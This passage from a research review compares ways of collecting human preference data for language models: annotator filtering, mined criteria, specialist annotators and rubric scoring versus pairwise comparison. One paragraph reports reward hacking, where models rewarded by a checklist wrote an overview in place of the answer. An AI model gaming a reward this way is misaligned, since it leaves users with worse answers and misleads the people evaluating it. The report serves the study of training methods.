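The method fails when the two models are equally good, because careful and careless users then choose each half the time. A more serious problem is that the simulated attentive users all had the same taste. A real user who reads both answers carefully but often prefers the weaker model's because they are shorter might also choose the stronger model about half the time, and the algorithm would drop her as careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when users ask about different things, which could help if tastes vary by subject. Without some such correction, the filter removes careful users with unusual tastes along with careless ones, and the remaining choices reflect the majority's taste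 more than free judgment.

### How CritiQ Flow infers criteria

Anthropic's comparisons and Arena's votes can train a reward model, but they do not produce criteria that anyone can read. The CritiQ project of Guo and colleagues includes an algorithm for this, called CritiQ Flow. It works on one domain at a time:

1. People compare 25 pairs of texts for code, or 30 for mathematics or logic.
2. A language model searches a store of 342 criteria for those that suit the domain. The program tests these on the labeled pairs and keeps the 20 most accurate, provided that each is right more than half the time. If there are too few, a "manager" model, GPT-4o, writes more.
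3. For each criterion, a cheaper "worker" model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares the two texts in that respect alone. It can decline to answer if the criterion doesn't apply or the texts seem equal.
4. The program calculates each criterion's accuracy, counting only the pairs on which the worker gave an answer.
5. For code, the program keeps criteria with at least 90% accuracy and discards those at 80% or below, which the manager replaces with new ones. The thresholds for mathematics and logic are 80% and 70%.
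6. The manager rewrites the criteria in between. It sees each wrong judgment, the worker's reasoning and the human answer, and revises the description. The program accepts the new wording only if accuracy does not fall.
7. After three rounds (five for mathematics), the program selects the most accurate criteria from all rounds. To judge a new pair, the workers vote and the majority decides.

Rewriting can change a criterion a great deal. One criterion, on the efficiency of algorithms, started as four sentences about speed and memory use. The manager expanded it into something like an annotation guideline, several paragraphs long, with a definition, steps and examples. Many of the paragraphs explained when not to apply the criterion, such as when one of the files contains only configuration settings.

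Guo and colleagues tested the algorithm on their unanimous test pairs and removed parts of it to see what each contributed. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the models chose the same text as the annotators.

| Version | Code | Mathematics | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt without criteria | 82.0 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 76.0 |
| Full CritiQ Flow | 89.3 | 84.6 | 88.1 | 87.3 |
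| Without the rounds of revision | 86.4 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 83.5 |
| Without the store | 87.2 | 82.6 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| Without revision or store | 83.0 | 76.3 | 68.4 | 75.9 |
| All criteria in one prompt, no vote | 84.2 | 81.1 | 85.2 | 83.5 |

Without revision or the store, GPT-4o lists 20 plausible criteria and the workers vote on them. This method did no better than a plain prompt on average, and it did worse in logic. Adding the rounds of revision, which let the manager learn from the human answers, raised the average by about eight points. The comparisons therefore supplied information that the models did not have, or at least did not use unprompted. This gain is the strongest evidence in the project for inferring criteria from judgments.

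Separating the criteria also helped. Accuracy fell by almost four points when a single worker received all of them in one prompt.

Guo and colleagues then used the mined criteria to label 25,000 more pairs in each domain and trained a small scoring model on the results. This model matched the annotators about 90% of the time. For code, a language model further trained on text selected with the scorer averaged 53.9% on two programming tests, compared with 44.2% for a model trained on randomly selected code. The gains in mathematics and logic were smaller. These results show that the selected text was more useful for training, which agreement with the annotators alone would not show.

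### How much the algorithm discovers

CritiQ Flow is a weaker test of free judgment than it first appears, because its annotators worked under written guidelines. The algorithm may partly have recovered a standard that the researchers had already set. For instance, the code guideline listed proper comments as a sign of quality, and one of the published criteria is the usefulness of comments. A proper test of the view would need annotators who had no list of good and bad features.

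The store also contains written standards, because Guo and colleagues built it by using a language model to extract criteria from papers that introduced datasets. It seems to matter most in logic, where removing it lowered performance by more than six points, compared with about two in code and mathematics. So the algorithm relied most on what earlier researchers had written in the domain where the models' own lists of criteria were poorest. A domain with little published guidance would probably benefit less.

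Inferring the criteria also takes more work than writing light instructions. Guo and colleagues mined criteria separately for each domain, using new labeled pairs and separate prompts, and varied the accuracy thresholds. This is still much less work than training a team of annotators, but somebody has to decide where one domain ends and the next begins, which is a large part of the difficulty with general material.

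With so few pairs, a criterion can also look accurate by luck. In code, some of the surviving criteria had refusal rates above 60%, so their accuracy would rest on fewer than ten of the 25 pairs. A worker that guesses on five pairs will get all five right about 3% of the time, and the algorithm tries many criteria. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that too much rewriting can overfit a criterion to a small set of pairs. They told the manager to keep criteria simple and concise, but the criterion on efficiency suggests that it did not always do so. The vote as a whole holds up on unseen pairs within each domain, but individual criteria could still be unsound, because a majority vote can be right even when a few of its criteria are bad.

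### Inferring principles from the comparisons alone

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with the annotators' judgments and looks for a short list of written principles from which a language model can reproduce those judgments. The name refers to constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges texts by a written list of principles, or constitution.

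A language model is given one comparison at a time and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each principle to the comparisons, and the program counts how often the principle gives the right answer, the wrong answer or no answer. It drops principles that do not help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, and ranks the rest by right answers minus wrong ones.

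This ranking favors different criteria from CritiQ Flow's. A principle that applies to 10 of 30 pairs and is right on 9 is 90% accurate and has a net score of 8. One that applies to all 30 and is right on 20 is 67% accurate and has a net score of 10. Findeis and colleagues would rank the second higher, while CritiQ Flow would keep the first and discard the second. For general material, choosing between the two rules means choosing between broad principles that are often wrong and narrow ones that often don't apply.

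Findeis and colleagues tested their method on ordinary human preferences from a public dataset, using 65 pairs to find the principles and another 65 to test them. The principles brought no real improvement over a model that chose the output it thought best, presumably because that model had already learned similar preferences. The researchers then reversed every label, so that the text people had rejected counted as better. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time without the principles and 66% with them. The principles must have carried information from the data in this test, since the model's own preferences were the opposite of the labels. When the researchers repeated the test using 324 pairs to find the principles, agreement was 61%, so more data did not obviously help.

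The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels, even when given the same principles. A written criterion is useful only if the judge can follow it. Guo and colleagues gave their mined criteria to language models and not to people, so whether such criteria would make human annotators more consistent is an open question.

Findeis and colleagues describe their principles as a "lossy", non-unique compression of the judgments. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why some loss is unavoidable. We can work out which of two texts should win if we know which criteria each meets and how much each criterion counts, but we cannot work backwards from the winner to the criteria. Suppose the preferred text is both more accurate and longer in all 30 labeled pairs. "Prefer the more accurate text" and "prefer the longer text" then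 fit the data equally well, and no algorithm can choose between them without further pairs in which the more accurate text is not the longer one.

Later methods mostly try to produce a better list of criteria. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) describes a method that proposes criteria for individual pairs, checks them, and compresses them into a small core set. *CDRRM* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for producing coarse and overlapping criteria, and derives its own from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Checking criteria against human choices appears essential. In *C2* (2026), a reward model became less accurate when it used criteria it had written itself. But a better list cannot settle whether annotators preferred accuracy or length if the more accurate response in every labeled pair is also the longer one.

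Inferring the criteria afterwards also cannot correct a bias in the choices. If crowdworkers reward broken web links, a criterion such as "prefer answers that cite sources" will score well, and the algorithm will keep it. A developer can read the criterion and delete it, which is an advantage over an ordinary reward model. Findeis and colleagues propose using their method in this way, to detect biases in existing datasets. But the developer cannot tell from the comparisons whether a criterion such as "prefer the more confident answer" is a shared mistake or a real preference, so if she deletes it, she is applying her own standard.

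## The view that comparisons should come from people who know the domain

Some of the mistakes that annotators share come from ignorance rather than taste. Suppose two answers state the dose of a children's medicine and one has a misplaced decimal point. A guideline can tell annotators to put accuracy first, but a layperson who follows it will still choose the answer that reads better, because both doses look plausible to her. She is just as likely to miss that a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, or that a court would not enforce a contract clause. On this view, reliability across domains depends more on whom developers recruit than on how they word the instructions.

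Hiring more laypeople does not solve the problem. If the wrong answer is the more fluent one and each layperson independently picks it 60% of the time, a majority of three picks it about 65% of the time, and a majority of nine about 73%. A search engine helps them check isolated facts, but it helps much less with deciding whether one line of a proof follows from the line before.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes what specialists notice in a language model's answers to scholarly questions. One expert traced a logical inconsistency to the system's failure to treat two states as mutually exclusive. Most experts preferred a statement of limits to an unreliable attempt at an answer, and some worried that believable fabrications would mislead the general public, which includes ordinary crowdworkers.

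### NVIDIA's specialist pools

NVIDIA put this view into practice with HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of 40,476 comparisons involving more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Scale AI recruited the annotators for general subjects, STEM and code, and a second vendor, Translated, recruited those for other languages. The last column of the table shows how many of the annotators' written reasons contained a word related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing".

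| Subset | Comparisons | Extra entry requirement | Weighted kappa | Reasons mentioning correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | none | 0.896 | 49.4% |
| STEM | 4,918 | degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 | 62.4% |
| Code | 8,857 | work experience in software engineering | 0.897 | 55.1% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | fluency in the language | 0.857 | 41.9% |

All four pools worked from the same basic guideline. Annotators rated each response for correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, then stated a preference, which was supposed to be based mainly on helpfulness. They could search the web but could not use AI tools. The guideline also covered when to skip a task. For example, annotators outside the code pool had to flag and skip any task that required real programming. Like recruiting for expertise, this rule helps keep people from guessing about material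 they don't understand.

The agreement figures come from filtered data, so they don't show that specialists are more reliable, and HelpSteer2-Preference reached a similar value without specialist pools. Wang and colleagues attribute the more frequent mentions of correctness in STEM and code to the subject matter, since correctness matters less in a story. Specialists may also have caught more errors, but each pool judged its own material, so we can't distinguish the two explanations using the percentages.

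The vendor may matter too. Annotators from Scale AI mostly chose the stronger grades of preference, while those from Translated tended to choose slight ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI had trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to state stronger preferences, although the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

A larger gap is that annotators had to skip every request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, which the guideline treats as high-risk. This is a sensible precaution for a public dataset, but it means the largest project of this kind described here contains nothing about dosages or contracts, where the case for specialists is strongest. Other projects have covered such areas, and JudgmentBench used practising lawyers as annotators.

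### What the reward models gained

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the data and tested them on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, in which the model must score a correct response above an incorrect one. Some incorrect responses in RM-Bench differ from the correct ones by a single word. The new models reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, while the best previous reward models had scored 70.1% and 64.3%.

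About half of that gain came from a newer starting model. When Wang and colleagues trained that newer model on the older HelpSteer2 data, it scored 77.3% and 68.6%, so the new comparisons added about five points on each benchmark. They also trained models on single subsets. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training data | RM-Bench overall | RM-Bench math | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench overall | JudgeBench coding |
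|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 74.1 | 63.7 | 68.6 | 54.8 |
| General only | 77.1 | 79.8 | 63.1 | 69.7 | 59.5 |
| STEM only | 78.4 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| Code only | 73.5 | 71.4 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 54.8 |
| Multilingual only | 82.4 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 69.4 | 59.5 |
| General, STEM and code | 79.9 | 84.5 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 66.7 |

The model trained on software engineers' comparisons tied for last on JudgeBench's coding problems with the model trained on the older data, though it should have done best on code if specialist judgment were what mattered most. Wang and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that both benchmarks test only whether the code works, while the guideline told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well. The engineers apparently followed it, so the wording of the instructions still mattered a good deal after specialists had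 been recruited.

The STEM subset modestly supports this view, since it produced a model about as good as the general subset did with roughly a quarter as many comparisons. However, the model that scored highest on RM-Bench was trained on comparisons from annotators recruited for their languages rather than their subject knowledge. This multilingual model did well mainly because response length affected its accuracy less. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points when the incorrect response was longer, compared with 24.8 points for the model trained on the three English subsets.

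That advantage did not carry over to training a chatbot. Wang and colleagues used each reward model to tune Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which initially scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The English reward model raised the score to 87.0, the multilingual one to only 69.8, and an earlier NVIDIA reward model to 80.7. The English data are clearly useful, but the specialists' contribution is unknown because nearly 60% of the English comparisons came from the general pool.

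### Professionals set the test and others do the work

Developers can also use a few professionals to select a larger workforce. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) did this in *HPSv3* for AI-generated images, where annotators choose the better of two pictures made from the same description. Twenty professional artists first labeled 600 pairs, with a "convergence rate" of 80%, apparently the average share who chose the same picture. Each candidate annotator then judged 20 random pairs from this set and had to match the reference answer on at least 16.

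The test reliably excludes people who guess, who would pass about 0.6% of the time. It is worse at finer distinctions. A candidate who agrees with the reference on 70% of pairs in the long run would pass 24% of the time, and one who agrees on 80% would pass 63% of the time. If the artists agreed with their own consensus on 80% of pairs, more than a third of them would fail a given attempt.

Annotators who passed the screening judged pictures for aesthetics, fit with the description and overall coherence. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues trained their model only on pairs with more than 95% confidence. Average convergence was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in the predecessor dataset. Ma and colleagues present this increase as a sign of better annotation, and the screening probably helped. But the new dataset also adds high-quality photographs and pictures from newer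 models, and a wider range of quality makes many comparisons easier.

Lv and colleagues also required an 80% match, but with answers the researchers had agreed on. Using artists' answers instead gives the test outside authority, and it spares the artists from judging about a million pairs. This approach works best where laypeople who pass the test can see what the professional sees. Candidates judging drug doses could pass a 20-item test on drugs they happen to know and still miss an error in the dose of another drug.

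### Experts and laypeople compared

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) comes closest to directly testing whether expertise changes a comparison. In 10,920 judgments, 28 readers with training from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing programs and 516 college-educated general readers compared passages by human writers with passages by AI models. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human passages for writing quality. Their odds of choosing the AI passage were 0.13 times the odds of choosing the human one. General readers leaned toward the AI passages, with a corresponding figure of 1.82.

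The MFA-trained readers also agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. Their kappa was 0.58 for how faithfully a passage captured a style and 0.41 for writing quality, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 for the general readers. The trained readers' comparisons would make a usable dataset. An individual general reader's comparisons would be close to noise, although enough general readers together show a clear average preference. The two datasets would also train reward models in opposite directions on writing quality. Unlike with an arithmetic error, whether the trained readers are right about writing quality depends on whom the writing is for.

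Experts also agreed with one another more than crowdworkers did in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), although both groups gave ratings instead of choosing between texts. Three communication experts and the crowdworkers assessed 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. The experts' median weighted kappa across 21 criteria was 0.58.

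The experts' kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 across criteria. They agreed well on whether the supporter gave practical advice (0.77) or explored the other person's feelings (0.76), both of which are visible in the text. On whether a response communicated an understanding of those feelings, their kappa was 0.29. Reliability therefore depended largely on the criterion, even among people with the same training. Kumar and colleagues attribute some of the low values to unclear definitions, which is a reason to improve the wording even for experts. They also note that crowdworkers tend not to read complex guidelines, so a well-written definition may help only people who are willing to study it.

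Asking annotators whether they are experts is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators decided whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not. Local students with relevant training reached 80.8%. The study suggests that crowdworkers did not realize the recruitment platform's category "English language" meant linguistics. The local students may also have paid closer attention.

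### Experts who disagree

Domain experts still disagree about hard material. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared subject-matter experts, attentive non-experts, crowdworkers and language models at assigning codes to texts. Agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where the language models disagreed, and agreement among the non-experts fell similarly. This suggests that projects could save money by sending scarce specialists only the texts on which several models disagree, though they would then miss any text on which all the models make the same mistake.

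For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, to rank AI-written research reports on computer science. Each expert read three reports and ranked them by personal preference, with ties allowed. On 600 pairs, two experts gave the same answer only 55.0% of the time.

Ties account for part of this low figure, since a pair counts as a disagreement when only one expert declares a tie. Hwang and colleagues say that agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit for such cases. But half credit for every disagreement would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%, so the higher figure must come from a more generous rule.

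The experts also disagreed about what makes a report good. They rated some of the reports for relevance, coverage and citations before ranking them. One expert's rankings followed her own ratings for relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether the cited sources supported the claims. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers need to understand such disagreement, not just treat it as a data-cleaning problem.

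Hwang and colleagues then asked whether deeper knowledge of the topic helps. In one setting, near-experts judged reports on questions within or near their field. In another, deep experts each wrote five questions on a topic they knew intimately, often from their own research, and judged the answers. A language model judge matched the experts' overall preferences on 65.0% of pairs in the first setting and 57.3% in the second. When the experts saw the model's reasons for disagreeing with them about relevance, near-experts conceded more often, while deep experts tended to treat the difference as subjective.

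Hwang and colleagues conclude that language models can stand in for near-experts but not yet for deep experts. That may be right, but the overall gap is based on only 60 pairs in one setting and 75 in the other, and could easily have arisen by chance. The questions also differed between settings, as did one of the systems that wrote the reports.

This design also made it impossible to measure agreement between annotators, because only the expert who wrote a question judged its answers. Nobody else in the group knew the topic as well. Finding a second person who can check the first one's judgments gets harder as developers require narrower expertise.

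### The market for specialists

Specialists are expensive, though perhaps less so than one would expect. Hwang and colleagues paid about $31 an hour, and their experts took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, or roughly $8 for each of the three pairs. At that rate, three judgments on each of 5,000 pairs would cost a little over $120,000 for a single field. A large AI company could pay that for dozens of fields. Finding the specialists may be harder, and Wang and colleagues describe expert annotators outside general chat as "hard to recruit".

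An industry now recruits people with domain knowledge to train AI. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on professionals who train AI to do their own jobs, describes Mercor, a company founded in 2023 that began by matching engineers with technology firms. AI developers asked Mercor for professionals who could produce training data, and the company says about 30,000 now work on its platform each week. Much of their work is describing what a good answer looks like.

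It is less clear how carefully these firms match people to tasks. According to 凤凰网, a former journalist and content marketer whom the report calls Katya joined a Mercor project on which hundreds of people were writing questions, ideal answers and criteria. The project paused after two days, and Mercor later canceled it. She was then offered work assessing conversations in which users, many apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam, practiced their English. The introductory session began 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She could presumably judge tone and whether the chatbot followed instructions, but she had no evident background in language teaching.

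bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, after a video interview with an AI system. The article also describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay when she ran over, and tripled the workforce on the project. An expert who has to hurry may do little better than a layperson, because checking a claim takes time even for someone who knows how to check it.

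Pay can also discourage checking. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* (circe) describes a student of mathematics and philosophy who writes problems for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, and marks the first wrong line in a model's reasoning. Other mathematicians on the platform must approve every problem. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but reviewing other people's problems, which made up half of the tasks, paid $25. These accounts each rest on one or two workers, so they illustrate possible problems but not how common they are.

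There is good evidence that firms are hiring specialists, but much less that they are dismissing generalists to do so. Arends (2026) reports in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* that the outsourcing firm Sama laid off more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract. The workers connected the decision with a newspaper exposé about Meta's camera glasses. Their account does not suggest that specialists took over the work.

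### Material without recognized experts

Recruiting people who know the domain is hardest for the kind of material the open problem concerns. A developer who needs comparisons of Python code can look for software engineers, but there is no obvious profession to consult about birthday messages, travel plans or advice on a quarrel between roommates.

General higher education does not fill the gap. All of Lv and colleagues' annotators had at least a master's degree, yet they agreed less about daily life and the arts than about law and science. In daily life and the arts, the people who know most about what makes a good answer may be those who would use it. Hwang and colleagues recommend near-experts over deep experts for predicting what general users want, because specialists' particular expectations can make their judgments differ from users'.

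A single request can also call for both kinds of judge. If someone asks for a letter contesting a medical bill, a lawyer can tell whether the legal claim holds, a billing clerk can tell whether the codes are right, and the sender can tell whether she would sign it. Even after recruiting all three, the developer still has to decide how to combine their answers when the lawyer prefers one letter and the sender prefers the other.

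## The view that itemised scoring should replace overall preferences

Supporters of this view want to replace overall preferences with total scores from a rubric, a list of criteria that annotators score separately. Suppose a developer has to combine the answers of a lawyer, a billing clerk and the person sending a letter. Instead of asking any of them which letter is better overall, she could ask the lawyer whether each letter earns three points for a sound legal claim, the clerk whether it earns two for the right billing codes, and the sender whether it earns one for an acceptable tone. She would then add up the points for each letter.

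Their best argument is that itemised scores show why a response received its total. The participant in the memory study who chose "A much better" gave no reason, whereas a rubric would have recorded which points each response earned. A rubric also limits each annotator's discretion, since someone who likes headings can't reward them unless the list includes them. Anyone who doubts a score can check it line by line and reweight the criteria without collecting new judgments.

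For general material, the most attractive feature of itemised scoring is that developers can write a new rubric for each task, so they no longer need one guideline that covers both contracts and birthday messages. However, they have to write many short rubrics, and each has to be good.

Annotators also tend to agree more often on single criteria than on overall preferences. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test built from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers marked models' answers against yes-or-no criteria and agreed on 94.5% of 200 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.82. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 88.9% of the time on whether a chatbot's response committed one stated violation, with a kappa of 0.76. Raw agreement on overall preferences in the OpenAI projects was mostly between 72% and 77%.

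These are easier questions, though, and some criteria remain hard to judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, experts' agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view. Even when annotators agree closely on each item, the total score may still rank texts in the wrong order.

### Rubrics as a training signal

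Developers already use rubric scores as rewards in training, mostly where no program can check the answer. *RUBAS* (2026) lists medical and scientific reasoning, instruction following and complex conversations among the uses, and describes AI agent safety as little explored.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, wrote a separate specification for each of 13,000 prompts before training began. GPT-5 wrote a weighted rubric from the prompt alone, and another model wrote short programs to check explicit demands such as a word limit. During training, a language model judged each criterion as "yes", "part" or "no", worth 1, 0.5 and 0:

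rubric score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of weights

If the judge gave "yes", "part" and "no" on the three criteria for the medical bill letter, which have weights 3, 2 and 1, the score would be (3 + 1 + 0) / 6, or about 0.67. The same judge gave the whole answer a global score out of ten, without seeing the rubric. The reward was a weighted average of the rubric score, the global score and the share of programmed checks that the answer passed. Weng and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the global score during training.

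Training on this reward raised four language models' average scores across five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. To find out which part of the reward mattered, Weng and colleagues ranked existing answers with different versions of it, then trained one small model on each version. The first column below gives results on RewardBench v2, which tests how well a reward identifies better answers. The other two show how well the trained model followed instructions (IFEval) and wrote (WritingBench).

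| Reward | RewardBench v2 | IFEval after training | WritingBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Existing reward model | 84.1 | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Global score only | 80.0 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 77.0 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and global score | 84.7 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, global score and programmed checks | 85.1 | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The rubric alone was worse than the global score at ranking answers, but it was a better training signal for writing by almost five points. Combining the two beat using either alone. This is good evidence for adding rubrics to an overall judgment, but weak evidence for replacing it. It also provides little evidence about human annotators, because language models wrote and applied the rubrics.

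Experts have written the criteria in other projects. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one in which these criteria served as rewards for models of very different sizes, and the gains carried over to unseen tests. A small training run in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each. The average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the researchers measured this on the same prompts they had used to pick the best of ten versions of the model, which probably overstates the improvement.

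A model in training can also learn to collect points without giving better answers. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), models rewarded for completing a checklist sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the original model.

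### Lawyers use both methods

Testing this view on people requires annotators from one pool to use both methods on the same material, and an independent way to tell which answer is better. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for legal work in *JudgmentBench*. They took 30 tasks from a private collection belonging to Harvey, a legal AI company. One task is to draft a more client-friendly indemnification clause, and another is to write questions for potential jurors. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it. The rubrics have between 2 and 26 criteria, about 13 on average, and include deductions for faults such as invented facts.

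To avoid defining quality by either method, the researchers set the quality of each answer when generating it. They had Claude Opus 4.6 answer each task at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", by asking for that level of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance, and generated 50 versions at each level. They deliberately kept the differences modest. When GPT-5.4 compared answers from neighboring levels, it chose the higher-level answer 69% of the time for one pair of levels and 67% for the other.

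The annotators were 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience. Eleven worked at two large law firms and took part pro bono. Snorkel AI, a data company, recruited the rest. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from task to task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

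| Measure | Rubrics | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single judgments that favor the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Tasks with "good" ahead of "intermediate" | 60.0% | 93.3% |
| Tasks with "excellent" ahead of "good" | 53.3% | 83.3% |
| Tasks with "excellent" ahead of "intermediate" | 56.7% | 96.7% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

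To calculate the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgments on each task by averaging the rubric scores and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons. They then scored how each method ordered the three levels, giving a task 1 if the order was right, 0.5 if two neighboring levels were swapped and −1 if the order was completely reversed. The comparisons were nearly perfect, while the rubrics did little better than a random order.

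The gap is much smaller for single judgments, where a tie between two rubric scores counts as half a win. Individual lawyers were not especially reliable at comparing answers. Two lawyers favored the same level only 55.3% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the answers. But errors partly cancel over many judgments, and each pair of levels in a task got 17 comparisons on average. If each comparison is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time, close to the shares in the table.

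More rubric scores would not necessarily have helped in the same way. If a rubric tends to give all three levels about the same score, having more lawyers use it won't recover the order of the levels.

### Why the rubrics separated the answers so poorly

Answers from two different levels earned the same points on about three-quarters of the criteria. Suppose a criterion gives a point for identifying the clause that a change of ownership would trigger. An excellent answer and an intermediate one may both identify it and get the point, even if only one explains what the client should do.

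Ties are only part of the explanation. On a rubric with 13 criteria, two answers would still differ on about three, which could be enough to rank them if those three reliably favored the better answer. But when "excellent" and "good" answers earned different points on a criterion, the excellent answer earned more in only about 55% of cases, and against "intermediate" answers in only about 57%. Some of this inconsistency is probably noise, since the calculation compares scores from different lawyers, some stricter than others.

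Yang and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The scores were spread over the whole range, so the rubrics were not too easy overall. Removing the deductions for faults made little difference to the lawyers' results, but a large difference when GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics. GPT-5.4 gave intermediate, good and excellent answers an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for their merits, which is the right order, but then deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for their faults. This left totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, which put the excellent answers last.

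In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 criteria corresponded to one of the six qualities the researchers had varied, but most of those 67 concerned completeness. Completeness is much easier to itemize than good judgment or nuance, because it can be turned into a list of points. This emphasis on completeness fits the argument that experienced people recognize qualities they cannot list, but it could equally mean that these rubrics needed more work.

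### The check for length

The comparisons also have a serious weakness, because the better answers were almost always longer. Someone who always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of pairs. The lawyers matched it in 66.9%, so they were not simply choosing by length, but length may still have influenced them.

Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing only the weaker answer in 300 of the earlier pairs and asking 12 of the lawyers who had judged them to judge them again. The new version was longer than the excellent answer by about as much as the old one had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the old weaker one 1,000, the new one had about 2,000. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

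A simple model divides the original advantage into a part that goes with length and a part that doesn't. Both parts help the excellent answer while it is longer, and the length part counts against it once it is shorter:

70.3% = 50% + other quality + length
43.7% = 50% + other quality − length

Solving these gives 13.3 points for length and 7.0 for everything else, so about 66% of the original advantage is associated with length. The estimate is rough, and the part unrelated to length could be anywhere from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

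Without the length effect, the excellent answer would win about 57% of the time. That isn't far above the rubrics' 54.2%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 300 pairs all included an excellent answer, and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so length may have raised the rubrics' figure too. Still, the result makes it much harder to treat the headline gap as a measure of how well lawyers perceive quality.

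This also doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. A longer legal memo may cover an exception that the shorter one omits, and asking a model for twice as many words can change more than the length. In the original pairs, lawyers were not more likely to choose the longer answer when the difference in length was bigger. They chose the higher-quality answer in 64.0% of pairs with the smallest differences and 65.7% of those with the largest.

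### What supporters of rubrics can reply

The experiment covers only commercial legal practice at large American firms, with no criminal, family or immigration law. Legal memos also depend heavily on judgment, so a rubric might do much better on material with more facts to check, such as the exam answers in *BLUEX v2*.

It also tested one set of rubrics. One task, on finding the right form for a proxy statement, had only two criteria, which can hardly rank three competent answers. Such rubrics may still help decide whether an answer is acceptable, but the legal rubrics mostly failed to separate answers that were all broadly acceptable. When Weng and colleagues had rubrics written for training, they asked for criteria that would do this, yet their rubrics still ranked answers less well than a single global score. Better design may therefore narrow the gap without closing it.

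The most serious reply is that the prompts behind the intended order raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear, or precise but shallow. When Yang and colleagues generated answers with mixed qualities, comparisons still beat rubrics by 58% to 45%, but GPT-5.4 made those judgments instead of lawyers.

The lawyers' comparisons give another reason for doubt. Those with seven years of experience or less favored the higher level about 74% of the time, while those with twenty years or more did so only 55.7% of the time. The most senior group had just seven people, so this could be chance. It could also mean that senior lawyers don't quite value what the model produced when asked for excellence. In that case, a rubric's failure to recover the intended order would count less against it. An attorney with over 30 years of experience had judged the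 differences realistic, but that is one person's opinion.

Even a rubric that ranks texts poorly can show a developer that a memo missed a deadline or invented a case, which a win or loss in a comparison cannot. Yang and colleagues accept this and suggest keeping rubrics where people need to know what is wrong with an answer. Guardrails are an obvious example, because they have to judge a single text rather than rank several.

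### Experts judge paintings in pairs and one at a time

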